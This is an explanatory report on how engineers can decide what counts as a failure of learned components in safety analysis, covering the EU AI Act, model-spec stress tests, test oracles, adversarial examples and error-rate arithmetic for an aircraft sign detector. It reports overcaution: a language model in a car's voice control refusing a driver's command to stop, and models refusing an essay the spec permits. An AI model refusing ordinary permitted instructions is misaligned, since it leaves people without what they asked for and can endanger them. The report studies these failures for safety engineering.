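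The European Union's AI Act has a similar ambiguity. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which it defines as any "incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to certain harms, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a system as malfunctioning if any of its functions does not perform as intended, or if the system falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation.

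The draft's examples of incidents or malfunctions include both misclassifications, which can be single wrong outputs, and significant drops in accuracy, which are changes in a rate. A car engineer might call a misclassification a functional insufficiency because nothing malfunctioned, but the Commission's list has no exception for such cases. The Commission also advises against drawing a strict line between incidents and malfunctions.

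The definition can be this broad because the Act requires a provider to report a misclassification only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Nobody needs to decide about the millions of wrong outputs that hurt no one. An FMEA team works before any harm has happened, so it can't use harm to narrow the list in the same way. It can borrow the idea of intended performance from the law, but it has to decide for itself which departures from that performance to include in the table.

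Providers do not yet have to work with the guidance every day. When the European Commission published the draft in September 2025, it expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. In its later proposal to amend the Act, the Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

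### Specifications written in prose

Developers of language models have gone further than most in writing down how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI has a model spec, and Anthropic has a constitution. These documents set out principles and rules for the model's answers, often with examples, and developers use them in training. A person or another model can judge whether an answer complies with the document.

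Such a document is a specification only if it settles the hard cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that such documents don't settle. They took pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 and had language models write requests that set one value against the other, which produced more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve its costs.

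Twelve models made by four companies answered these requests. The researchers scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly in favour), and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's document, the only detailed one that was public at the time. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote. Each figure below is a share of the 1,000 scenarios in its column.

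| Judges' verdict | Random scenarios | Scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one answer flagged | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five answers flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row, a subset of the row above it, is the most informative. When five models answer differently and the judges flag every answer, the document may allow no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues read the cases and found such contradictions. One principle requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others require it to avoid harm. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher but the answer might be dangerous, the model breaks one of these principles whether it helps or refuses.

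An analyst can't judge whether an output is a failure if the document doesn't cover the case. When the document contradicts itself about a case, every possible output is a failure, and no improvement to the model can prevent it. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the fault is then in the specification.

The researchers designed the scenarios to force a conflict, so the 5.1 per cent does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Five flagged answers can also mean that five models share a fault. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach because the document says the model should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Someone who gave more weight to the document's principles on factual accuracy could defend the refusal.

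The document can also be too coarse to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm. The judges passed all five answers, although only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself.

The judges often disagreed. On the same 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 rated the answer compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the principle of factual accuracy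 because it left out established science.

An analyst who used the document to count failures would therefore get very different totals from different judges. Among the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, a majority of judges flagged all five answers in 9.7 per cent. The figure is 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer.

Models trained to follow the same document still behave differently, which parallels *underspecification* in D'Amour's sense. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's five models differ in much more than a random seed, but in both cases something other than the developers' stated requirements determines the rest of the behavior. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reviews this work and attributes much of that behavior to annotators and training algorithms, which determine what happens when principles conflict or are too vague.

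Another difficulty arises when a company builds another developer's model into its product. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested four language models in an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into car actions. Each model received the same 30 commands, covering motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop. Feakins and colleagues link the refusal to a general tendency of such models to refuse too much, which comes from their original developers and is largely outside a car maker's control.

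Feakins and colleagues quote a definition from ISO/PAS 8800 under which an AI system's behaviour should match "the expected human intent of the system". When a driver wants to stop, that intent is obvious, so the refusal is a failure of the car's voice control, whatever the model's developer wrote. The car maker can add its own plain-language instructions. Feakins and colleagues treat such instructions as a form of specification, but warn that this approach remains untested in safety-critical use. An FMEA of the voice control should therefore take the intended function from the car and record the developer's document as a possible cause of the refusal.

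## Ways to judge an output wrong without a specification

Software testers call anything they can use to judge whether an output is right a "test oracle". It can be a written specification, a set of labels or a person who knows the answer. Testers often have no oracle, and this is called the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described it in 1982 in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, and observed that people write many programs because they don't know the answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the problem as the challenge of distinguishing, for a given input, correct behaviour from behaviour that may be incorrect. Without an automatic way to do this, a person has to judge each output.

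A person can usually judge a sign detector's output on one image in a second or two, but can't do this for the millions of images that a fleet of vehicles records. Engineers therefore use substitutes that can reject some outputs without anyone knowing the right one. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats all oracles as fallible aids and says that a tester who relies on one can make two mistakes, accepting a wrong output (a miss) or rejecting a right one (a false alarm).

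### Properties that every acceptable output must have

A partial specification lists properties that are necessary but not sufficient for an output to be correct, so an output that lacks any of them is wrong. One example, from Salay and colleagues, is the rule that no pedestrian is more than nine feet (about 2.7 metres) tall.

Suppose a detector draws a box 400 pixels tall around what it labels a pedestrian, and a laser scanner measures the distance to the object as 15 metres. If the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, the object's height is 400 × 15 / 1,000, or 6 metres. No person is that tall, so if the scanner is right, an engineer can reject the output without looking at the image. The "pedestrian" might be a figure on a billboard. The check needs no label, so the car can run it while driving. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider this kind of monitoring essential because a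 partial specification always leaves gaps.

Engineers cannot use the height rule to find a missed pedestrian, because the detector draws no box to check. A detector that never reported anyone would satisfy every rule about the size and shape of boxes. Engineers can add a rule that a pedestrian must not vanish from one image to the next, but that only helps if the detector found the pedestrian in an earlier image.

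Stricter properties catch more errors but can also cause false alarms. Shahbeigi and Hawkins mention describing pedestrians by a jointed wireframe, similar to a stick figure. If the wireframe had two walking legs, the rule would reject many lampposts mistaken for pedestrians, but also correct detections of people in wheelchairs. Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that it is hard to say when a partial specification is sufficient.

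### Changes with a predictable effect

An engineer who doesn't know the right output for an image may still know how the output should change when the image does. Light fog should not affect whether a detector reports a sign. If a network steers a car from camera images, and someone mirrors a photograph of an empty road, an angle of 5 degrees to the left should become 5 degrees to the right. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation and write it as

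*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *R*(*f*(*x*)),

where *T* is the change to the input and *R* is the matching change to the output. For the fog, *R* leaves the output alone. For the mirrored road, *R* swaps left and right.

Suppose the correct outputs *g* obey the relation, so that *g*(*T*(*x*)) = *R*(*g*(*x*)). If the model *f* is right about both images, *x* and *T*(*x*), then *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *g*(*T*(*x*)) = *R*(*g*(*x*)) = *R*(*f*(*x*)), and the model obeys the relation too. So if the model breaks the relation, at least one of its two outputs is wrong.

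If a detector outputs "sign" for a photograph and "no sign" for a foggy copy, one of the outputs is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The detector may have missed a real sign in the fog, or it may have mistaken a round red advertisement for a sign in the clear photograph. The test only identifies inconsistent pairs, so an analyst who wants to count wrong outputs still has to determine which output in each pair is wrong.

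For example, suppose an engineer runs the detector on 1,000 photographs and a foggy copy of each, and its answers differ in 60 pairs. Since there are only two possible answers, each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong output. In each of the other 940 pairs, both outputs could be right or both could be wrong. The number of wrong outputs is therefore between 60 and 1,940 out of 2,000, or between 3 and 97 per cent. A detector that answered "no sign" to everything would pass the test with no differing pairs. If the engineer has labels for the original photographs, those labels also apply to the foggy copies and identify the wrong outputs, but then the test depends on labels again.

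Researchers have used metamorphic relations to test driving systems in extreme weather, with tools such as DeepTest and DeepRoad. Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that these methods had shown promise for single networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. But all ten companies where they interviewed developers worked on systems built from several modules, as did 69 per cent of the 100 developers they surveyed. They also found that researchers were testing simple changes to images, while developers needed complex traffic scenarios. A metamorphic relation is easy to state for rain on a camera image but much harder to state for a cyclist swerving around a parked van, because a car can respond acceptably to the cyclist in several ways.

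Sometimes the relation itself is false. Mirroring a "turn left" sign makes it a "turn right" sign, and with enough fog nobody could tell whether there is a sign. To use the fog relation, an engineer has to decide how much fog is too much.

### Changes that people tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set that limit by experiment. Their principle is that a change to an image should not affect a model's decision if it does not affect a person's.

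They first chose a scale of visual change, from 0 to 1, that works for frost, blur and other changes alike. A change scores 0 if people can't notice it or if it improves the image. Otherwise it scores 1 minus a standard estimate of how much visual information survives. They did not use the settings of the image-editing software because the same increase in brightness makes a dark photograph easier to read and a bright one harder. To choose realistic changes, they started from a checklist of 1,470 hazards for computer vision, kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent, and ended up with eight types of change.

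About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw images for a fifth of a second each and answered "car" or "not car". There were 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each type of change, and five people judged every image, which produced 80,000 answers. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues then found the amount of change at which people's performance dropped significantly. They did this separately for accuracy and for consistency, which is how often people gave the altered image the same answer as the original.

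| Type of change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |

By contrast, people's answers became less consistent long before their accuracy fell. That can happen if about as many new mistakes appear as old ones disappear.

The model must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals when the alteration is within the accuracy limit. When the alteration is within the consistency limit, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the alteration is tiny. The consistency requirement needs no labels, and is in effect a metamorphic relation that applies to a rate instead of a single pair of images.

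Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some came close. Frost reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 only from 99.6 to 99.1 per cent, but another model, tested on smaller images, fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed. Measuring consistency also revealed a weakness that didn't show up in the accuracy results. One model came second out of seven for preserving its accuracy on compressed images but last for consistency, keeping only 93.7 per cent of its answers against a requirement of 99.9.

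The accuracy requirement compares a model only with itself. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet-50 classified one of three photographs correctly. It also classified one in three of the brightened versions correctly, so it met the requirement despite being wrong about two of the three originals. Someone still has to judge the originals by another standard. The limits also depend on the kind of image. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 with ordinary photographs but 0.61 with a set of small, blurry ones, so a company with a different camera would have to repeat the experiment.

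Human performance is a poor standard for tasks that people do badly. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of detecting malicious software. Even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it, and running every program in a safe environment is slow. The paper suggests comparing models with one another instead.

### Disagreement between models

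If several models give different outputs for the same input on the same task, and only one output can be right, at least one model is wrong. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classifies comparing models in this way as a pseudo-oracle, because the other models stand in for the missing reference.

Models that do well on ordinary inputs rarely disagree about them, so Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which they disagree. It starts with an unlabelled input on which the models agree, then changes it in small steps chosen to make one model less confident in the shared answer while the others still give that answer. The search also favours inputs that activate parts of the networks that earlier tests did not activate, so that it doesn't keep finding the same weakness. Users can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting.

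A car-steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but when the testing tool DeepXplore darkened the image slightly, the network turned right, towards the guardrail. Across 15 models for tasks including driving, image recognition and malware detection, DeepXplore found thousands of such cases, averaging about one per second on a laptop.

Like a broken metamorphic relation, a disagreement between two models doesn't show which output is wrong. With three or more models, engineers can take a majority vote. Pei and colleagues used such votes to label the new inputs automatically, and retraining models on those inputs improved accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

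The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, because they don't disagree. Pei and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it unlikely, since developers mostly build and train their models independently. That seems too optimistic. All 50 of the classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained did about equally badly on household objects in unusual positions, and models from different developers often learn from similar data. If two of three models share an error, a majority vote marks the correct model as wrong, and retraining that model on the result would teach it the error.

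Disagreement between models can also be a false alarm. Two driving models may pass an obstacle on different sides, both safely. Sometimes a disagreement points to a problem outside the models. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used disagreements between language models to find gaps and contradictions in a developer's document. In an FMEA, then, a disagreement is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a failure in itself.

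### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output, often so slightly that people see no difference. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case. Researchers made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Under Hu and colleagues' proposed standard, this is clearly an error, because the visual change is 0 and everyone can still see a panda.

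Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks make these mistakes because they have learned something true about the data. In their terms, a feature is any number φ(*x*) that one can calculate from an image, such as how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose there are two classes, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

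average of *y* · φ(*x*) > 0.

It is robust if this is still true after an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

average of the lowest possible *y* · φ(*x* + δ) > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps with ordinary images, but an adversary can cancel or reverse it with a change that people don't notice. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

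To test whether non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues took training images from ten classes and altered each one slightly until a network assigned it to a chosen target class. They then relabelled each image with its target class, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

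| Training images | How the labels look to a person | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | right | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random class | unrelated to the picture | 63.3% |
| Altered towards a class determined by the original one | always wrong | 43.7% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy. In the last row, everything a person could see in the training images pointed to the wrong class. If every training picture of a dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns only the visible features of dogs will call every dog in the test a cat. To reach 43.7 per cent, the network must have learned from the invisible alterations, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs.

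This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so they can make the same mistake. Pei and colleagues had thought such shared mistakes were unlikely.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a "human-centric phenomenon". A learning algorithm doesn't distinguish between predictive patterns that people can see, such as a tail or ears, and those they can't. The network may therefore be responding correctly to something people can't see, rather than making an error.

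Buckner accepts that these features are more than random noise but argues that they may be artefacts rather than real properties of the objects. Artefacts are patterns that help with prediction but come partly from the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is a good clue to where the light was, although there was no bright disc in the scene. A feature isn't an artefact just because people can't see it, since some birds see colours in each other's plumage that are invisible to us. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what the investigator wants to know. Buckner adds that adversarial images are usually artificial, so there is usually no fact about what they "really" depict and little basis for deciding whether the person or the network is right.

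Some images that a computer generates from scratch look like meaningless patterns to people, yet networks assign them to a class with high confidence. Buckner cites experiments in which people guessed the computer's label for such images more often than they would by chance, so the patterns evidently resemble something. But no object was in front of a camera, so there may be nothing for the label to be right or wrong about.

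This argument is less persuasive for a model built to do a particular task. In another of Buckner's examples, stickers on a stop sign caused a network to classify it as a yield sign. It was still a stop sign, whatever patterns the stickers added, because the authorities had put it there to make drivers stop. The network is meant to report which sign is there, so "yield" was a wrong output. Ilyas and colleagues give a good explanation of why networks produce outputs like this, but the non-robust features they describe can mislead even if they are usually reliable. In an FMEA, reliance on those features would go in the cause column, and the failure mode would be "reports the wrong sign".

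The stop sign also shows why the standard shouldn't rest entirely on what people perceive. Buckner describes an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a cat so that people with limited time to look often took it for a dog. Participants in the study by Hu and colleagues had only a fifth of a second. If judgments made that quickly set the standard, a network could call the cat a dog and still meet the requirement, even though the animal photographed was a cat.

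### Adversarial examples that other models do not share

Researchers still use the explanation that Ilyas and colleagues gave. *Ignition Phase* (2025), for example, attributes adversarial vulnerability mainly to non-robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the altered-label experiment and got similar results, with accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. But they also found adversarial examples that exploit quirks of a single trained network and do not depend on features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that there could be other causes of vulnerability, and these examples are evidence of one.

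To separate the two kinds, they trained four more copies of the network that differed only in their random seeds. For each altered image that fooled the original network, they measured how far the alteration shifted the copies' average output and compared that shift with the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most one step on a 255-step scale, 64.3 per cent of the successful adversarial examples shifted the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the typical difference. At eight steps, the share was 0.2 per cent.

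Comparing a network's outputs with those of retrained copies should expose many of the weakest attacks. Stronger attacks usually change the copies' outputs too, though not always to the same wrong answer, so disagreement is a less reliable sign of them.

Crawford and colleagues also tried what amounts to a metamorphic test. They flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured adversarial images, none of which should change the class. When the images came from an attack designed to fool one network and not its copies, the network returned to the correct class 85.7 per cent of the time, so the test would have caught most of them. Images from an ordinary attack kept the wrong class 95.1 per cent of the time. If someone used an ordinary attack on an image of a stop sign, the network would probably give the same wrong answer before and after the flip, and an engineer would need another source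 to learn that the image showed a stop sign.

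## One wrong output or a shortfall in performance

After finding that an output is wrong, an engineer still has to decide whether to record a failure. On one view, every wrong output is a failure. On another, a learned model is bound to make mistakes, and it has failed only if it makes them more often than its requirements allow. If a sign detector misses the signs in 8 per cent of images and its requirements allow 10 per cent, every miss is a failure on the first view, but the detector has not failed on the second.

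### A single fatal miss

A model can stay within its allowed failure rate and still fail, because that rate is made up of individual failures. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector is allowed to miss a hundred people in a million. It misses only one, and the car kills that person. If only a shortfall in performance counts, nothing failed, which is hard to accept. Engineers treat individual hardware faults as failures. A fuel valve may have an expected 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to open, but when one sticks, the engineer records a failure, even if the fleet's record matches the prediction exactly.

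An event is also more useful to an investigator than a rate. A failure to detect a pedestrian has a date, a place and a recorded image that someone can examine. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, blame several deaths on failures of systems with learned components in Uber's and Tesla's cars. An investigator would not normally start by asking whether those systems had acceptable average error rates.

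Averages also give equal weight to mistakes that differ in severity. Dong and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier. Taking a red light for green is dangerous, while taking a green light for red mostly affects performance. If two models each get 1 per cent of lights wrong, but one makes only the first mistake and the other only the second, both will pass or fail any limit on the overall error rate together.

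### A detector that errs every day

The opposing view looks better when the mistakes are frequent and harmless. Suppose Pai's sign detector for taxiing aircraft is used on an aircraft that makes three flights a day and meets two No Entry signs on each. The detector examines 12 images per sign, or 72 a day. If it misses the sign in a tenth of them, it makes about seven mistakes a day. But six detections out of 12 are enough to confirm a sign, so if the misses are independent, the aircraft will fail to confirm a sign about once in nine years. The crew are also watching for signs. It would therefore be odd to say that the detector fails seven times a day.

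An engineer could also do little about any one of the seven, since retraining might correct that image but cause an error on another. Dong and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that proving the complete absence of errors, even among small variations of one input, is neither necessary nor realistic, and that showing their probability is below a required threshold is enough. If every wrong output meant that the model had failed, practically every learned model would have failed, including the best ones, and the word "failed" would no longer help anyone choose between them.

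Pai counts every incorrect response as a failure when calculating the probability of failure, but calls the model's performance "insufficient" only when that probability exceeds the requirement. The two uses are consistent because an incorrect response is an event, while insufficient performance is a lasting property of the model.

Besides the rule, the two examples differ in the level of the system at which the mistake occurs. The fatal miss is a mistake by the whole car, whereas the seven daily mistakes are about single images, and a later step usually compensates for them. Much of the disagreement goes away once the analyst says which part of the system produced the wrong output.

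### The sign detector in numbers

Pai's requirements start with the aircraft and work down to the image, and the unit changes along the way. The safety assessment allows the alert to malfunction at most once in 1,000 flight hours. It allots a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight to the learned component failing to confirm a sign. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves this to set the target for one taxi operation, a probability below 2 in 10,000 of missing the sign.

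The next step is to find how often the network may miss the sign in a single image. The component misses the sign if seven or more of the 12 images fail. Let *p* be the probability of a miss in one image, and assume for now that the images are independent. The probability of exactly *i* misses is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12, written C(12, *i*), times the probability of each such pattern. The probability of missing the sign is then

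Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*),

where *i* runs from 7 to 12. With *p* = 0.1, the terms are as follows.

| Images missed | Ways to choose them | Probability per 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.68 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 220 | 0.02 |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | less than 0.001 |
| Total | | about 5 |

The total is the 5 in 100,000 mentioned earlier, a quarter of what the target allows. The probability reaches the target when *p* is about 12.4 per cent. Pai sets the limit at 10 per cent, which leaves a margin.

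That limit depends as much on the confirmation rule as on the danger. If five detections were enough, the same formula would allow the network to miss about 17 per cent of images, but if the rule required seven, it would allow only about 8 per cent. A network that misses 15 per cent would therefore be adequate only under the first rule. Engineers can't keep lowering the number of detections, though, because a component that needs fewer will more often confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves false detections for later work and warns that the present requirements are too optimistic because they don't account for them.

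Pai also limits the share of misses within one run of 12 images to 18.7 per cent, which is the expected number of misses (1.2) plus one standard deviation (about 1.04), divided by 12. This permits two missed images but not three. If engineers applied the limit to every run, a detector with independent misses at exactly 10 per cent would breach it on about 11 per cent of approaches, and would still confirm the sign on nearly all of them. The limit therefore makes more sense as a warning level than as a definition of failure.

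### When the images fail together

These results depend mainly on the assumption of independence. Pai's example assumes a top taxiing speed of about 15.4 metres per second and a detection distance of 85 metres. A pilot who takes three seconds to react travels 46 metres before braking, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. Snow on a sign and the angle of the sun hardly change in that time, so an error they cause in one image is likely to recur in the others.

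In the extreme case described earlier, all 12 images succeed or fail together and the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

A much better network could also be inadequate. At the imaginary mild airport, the detector misses 3 per cent of images, less than a third of the limit. But if conditions stay the same throughout each approach, the component also misses 3 per cent of signs, which is 150 times the target.

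Very little of this is enough to use up the margin. Suppose the images are independent on almost every approach, with a miss rate of 10 per cent, but on a few approaches the network misses the sign in all 12. The independent misses account for 5 signs in 100,000, and the target allows 20, so the network can miss the sign in every image on at most about 15 approaches in 100,000. Those approaches would raise the miss rate per image by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point. That increase would decide whether the component met its target, but no one would notice it in an ordinary test result.

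Pai defends using independence to set the requirements. Pai argues that random misses are worse than ideal behaviour but better than consistent failure, so any component that meets the requirements in testing will also meet the safety target. This holds only if engineers test whole approaches, as Pai asks, not just single images.

### How many images a test needs

The true miss rate is unknown, so engineers have to estimate it from a sample, and the choice of unit affects how large the sample must be. Pai uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a sufficient number of independent samples:

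*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured rate and the true one, and δ is the permitted probability of a larger difference. Pai sets δ at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between the 12.4 per cent that would just meet the target and the 10 per cent limit. These values give about 26,400 images.

This figure is conservative because the inequality holds for any data distribution. Pai notes that other methods could need fewer samples if their assumptions hold. With the usual normal approximation and a true miss rate near 10 per cent, about 6,800 images would be enough. Halving the tolerance ε quadruples the required number.

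Requiring independent samples can greatly increase the number of approaches the test needs. At 12 images per approach, an aircraft could collect 26,400 images in 2,200 approaches. But if the images in each approach succeed or fail together, those approaches provide only 2,200 independent samples, and the engineers need 26,400 approaches to get the same assurance.

They could instead test the target for missed signs directly. By the 3/*p* rule given earlier, 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would show with 95 per cent confidence that the component misses fewer than 2 in 10,000. This test assumes nothing about the images within an approach, but it does assume that the approaches are independent, so 15,000 approaches at one airport in one sunny month would not be enough. A component that meets the target can also fail the test. One that really misses 5 signs in 100,000 has only a 47 per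 cent chance of passing.

### Small cells of similar inputs

Dong and colleagues use a unit between the single output and the model's overall error rate. They divide the set of possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs in use fall into it and how likely the model is to be wrong about a random input from it. The overall probability of error is then

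Σ (share of use in the cell) · (chance of error in the cell),

summed over all the cells. This is the same quantity as Pai's probability of failure, but it comes in pieces that an engineer can inspect.

In their simplest example, each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, so the inputs lie in a square. The two closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart. The researchers therefore made the cells 0.004 wide, which divided the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250). To estimate the chance of error in a cell, they drew random points from it and counted how many the model got wrong.

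An invented example with three cells shows what the division adds.

| Cell | Share of use | Chance of error | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Less common | 9% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Rare | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |

The three cells contribute almost equally to the overall error rate of 2.6 per cent, but they call for different responses. The model is right 99 times out of 100 in the common cell and usually wrong in the rare one. An analyst who saw only the overall rate would not know that the model usually fails in the rare cell.

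The method's weak point is that it needs a correct answer for every cell. Where a cell contains labelled examples, they supply the answer, and if the labels conflict, Dong and colleagues cautiously treat the model as always wrong there. Many cells contain no labelled examples. For those, they take a majority vote of the model's own outputs, which requires assuming that the model does better than random guessing in every cell.

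Suppose the rare cell in the table has no labelled examples and there are only two possible answers. The model is wrong about 80 per cent of the points in the cell, so the vote picks the wrong answer and the method counts the 20 per cent of outputs that are correct as the errors. The estimate for the whole model falls from 2.6 to 2.0 per cent. If the model were wrong about every point in the cell, the method would find no errors there. For cells without labelled examples, the estimate is therefore least reliable when the model makes consistent mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, which are the mistakes a safety engineer most needs to find.

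The shares of use can be wrong too. Dong and colleagues assume at first that the data set reflects real use, but they point out that developers often collect balanced training data so that the model learns every class. An engineer can learn little about how often drivers meet stop signs and speed limit signs from a data set with equal numbers of each.

Images are harder to test this way because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in the input. If an engineer divided each pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image into 250 levels, the number of cells would have about 1,880 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore compress images into a smaller set of features, use those features to estimate which images are common, and test only a random sample of cells. This makes the calculation possible, but the sample may miss all the rare cells where the model is usually wrong.

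Pai calls this kind of work bottom-up because it starts from data and a trained model, while Pai's own method starts from the safety target and works down. The two fit together fairly well because the target determines how many errors the system can tolerate, and the cells help engineers estimate how many a trained model makes and where. But a cell is too small to have its own line in an FMEA and has no obvious name, so engineers would have to group cells into larger regions that they can name, such as images taken at night.

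### Right every time

Some users need more than a low error rate on single answers. A company that lets a language model process invoices unattended wants it to get the same kind of invoice right every time, even when a supplier changes the layout. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models by this standard on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

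Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but they got credit for an average of only 85.8 per cent of families, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. When one success in four tries was enough, they solved every family. An analyst could therefore report an error rate of zero, about 3 per cent or about 14 per cent for the same models, depending on the scoring rule.

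The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes were spread evenly and independently, it would get 16 answers right in a row only about 70 per cent of the time. Its actual score was 92.4 per cent, so its mistakes must be concentrated in relatively few families.

Correlation between mistakes therefore ruins the sign detector's confirmation step, which relies on good images to make up for bad ones, but it raises the exam score, because several mistakes in one family lower the score no more than a single mistake does. The same reasoning applies to long tasks. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps. At 97 per cent per step, with independent mistakes and no chance to correct them, a model would fail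 more than half of all tasks with 23 steps. If the mistakes cluster in a few difficult tasks, it would complete more of the others.

An analyst shouldn't copy the exam's percentages into an FMEA as estimates of failures in use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam deliberately contains many questions that models get wrong. People wouldn't always manage a perfect run either, since Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt.

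The strict score also combines two kinds of inconsistency. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separately measures variation between repeated runs of one prompt and variation between versions of a prompt that differ only in seemingly irrelevant details. The distinction matters for the cause column of an FMEA. If a model gives different answers to an identical question, asking several times and taking the majority answer may help. Repetition won't help if the model always fails when the invoice has a different layout, and the developers need to improve how it handles layouts.

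### Choosing what to count

Suppose engineers test a sign detector on 1,000 approaches and collect 12 images on each. The network misses the sign in 960 of the 12,000 images. On 50 approaches it misses the sign in all 12 images, which accounts for 600 misses. The other 360 are spread thinly enough that the component still confirms the sign on each of the remaining 950 approaches. An engineer who counts images reports 960 failures, while one who counts approaches reports 50. A third compares the network's miss rate of 8 per cent with its limit of 10 per cent and reports no failure. A fourth compares the component's rate of missed signs, 5 per cent, with the target of 2 in 10,000 and reports one very serious shortfall.

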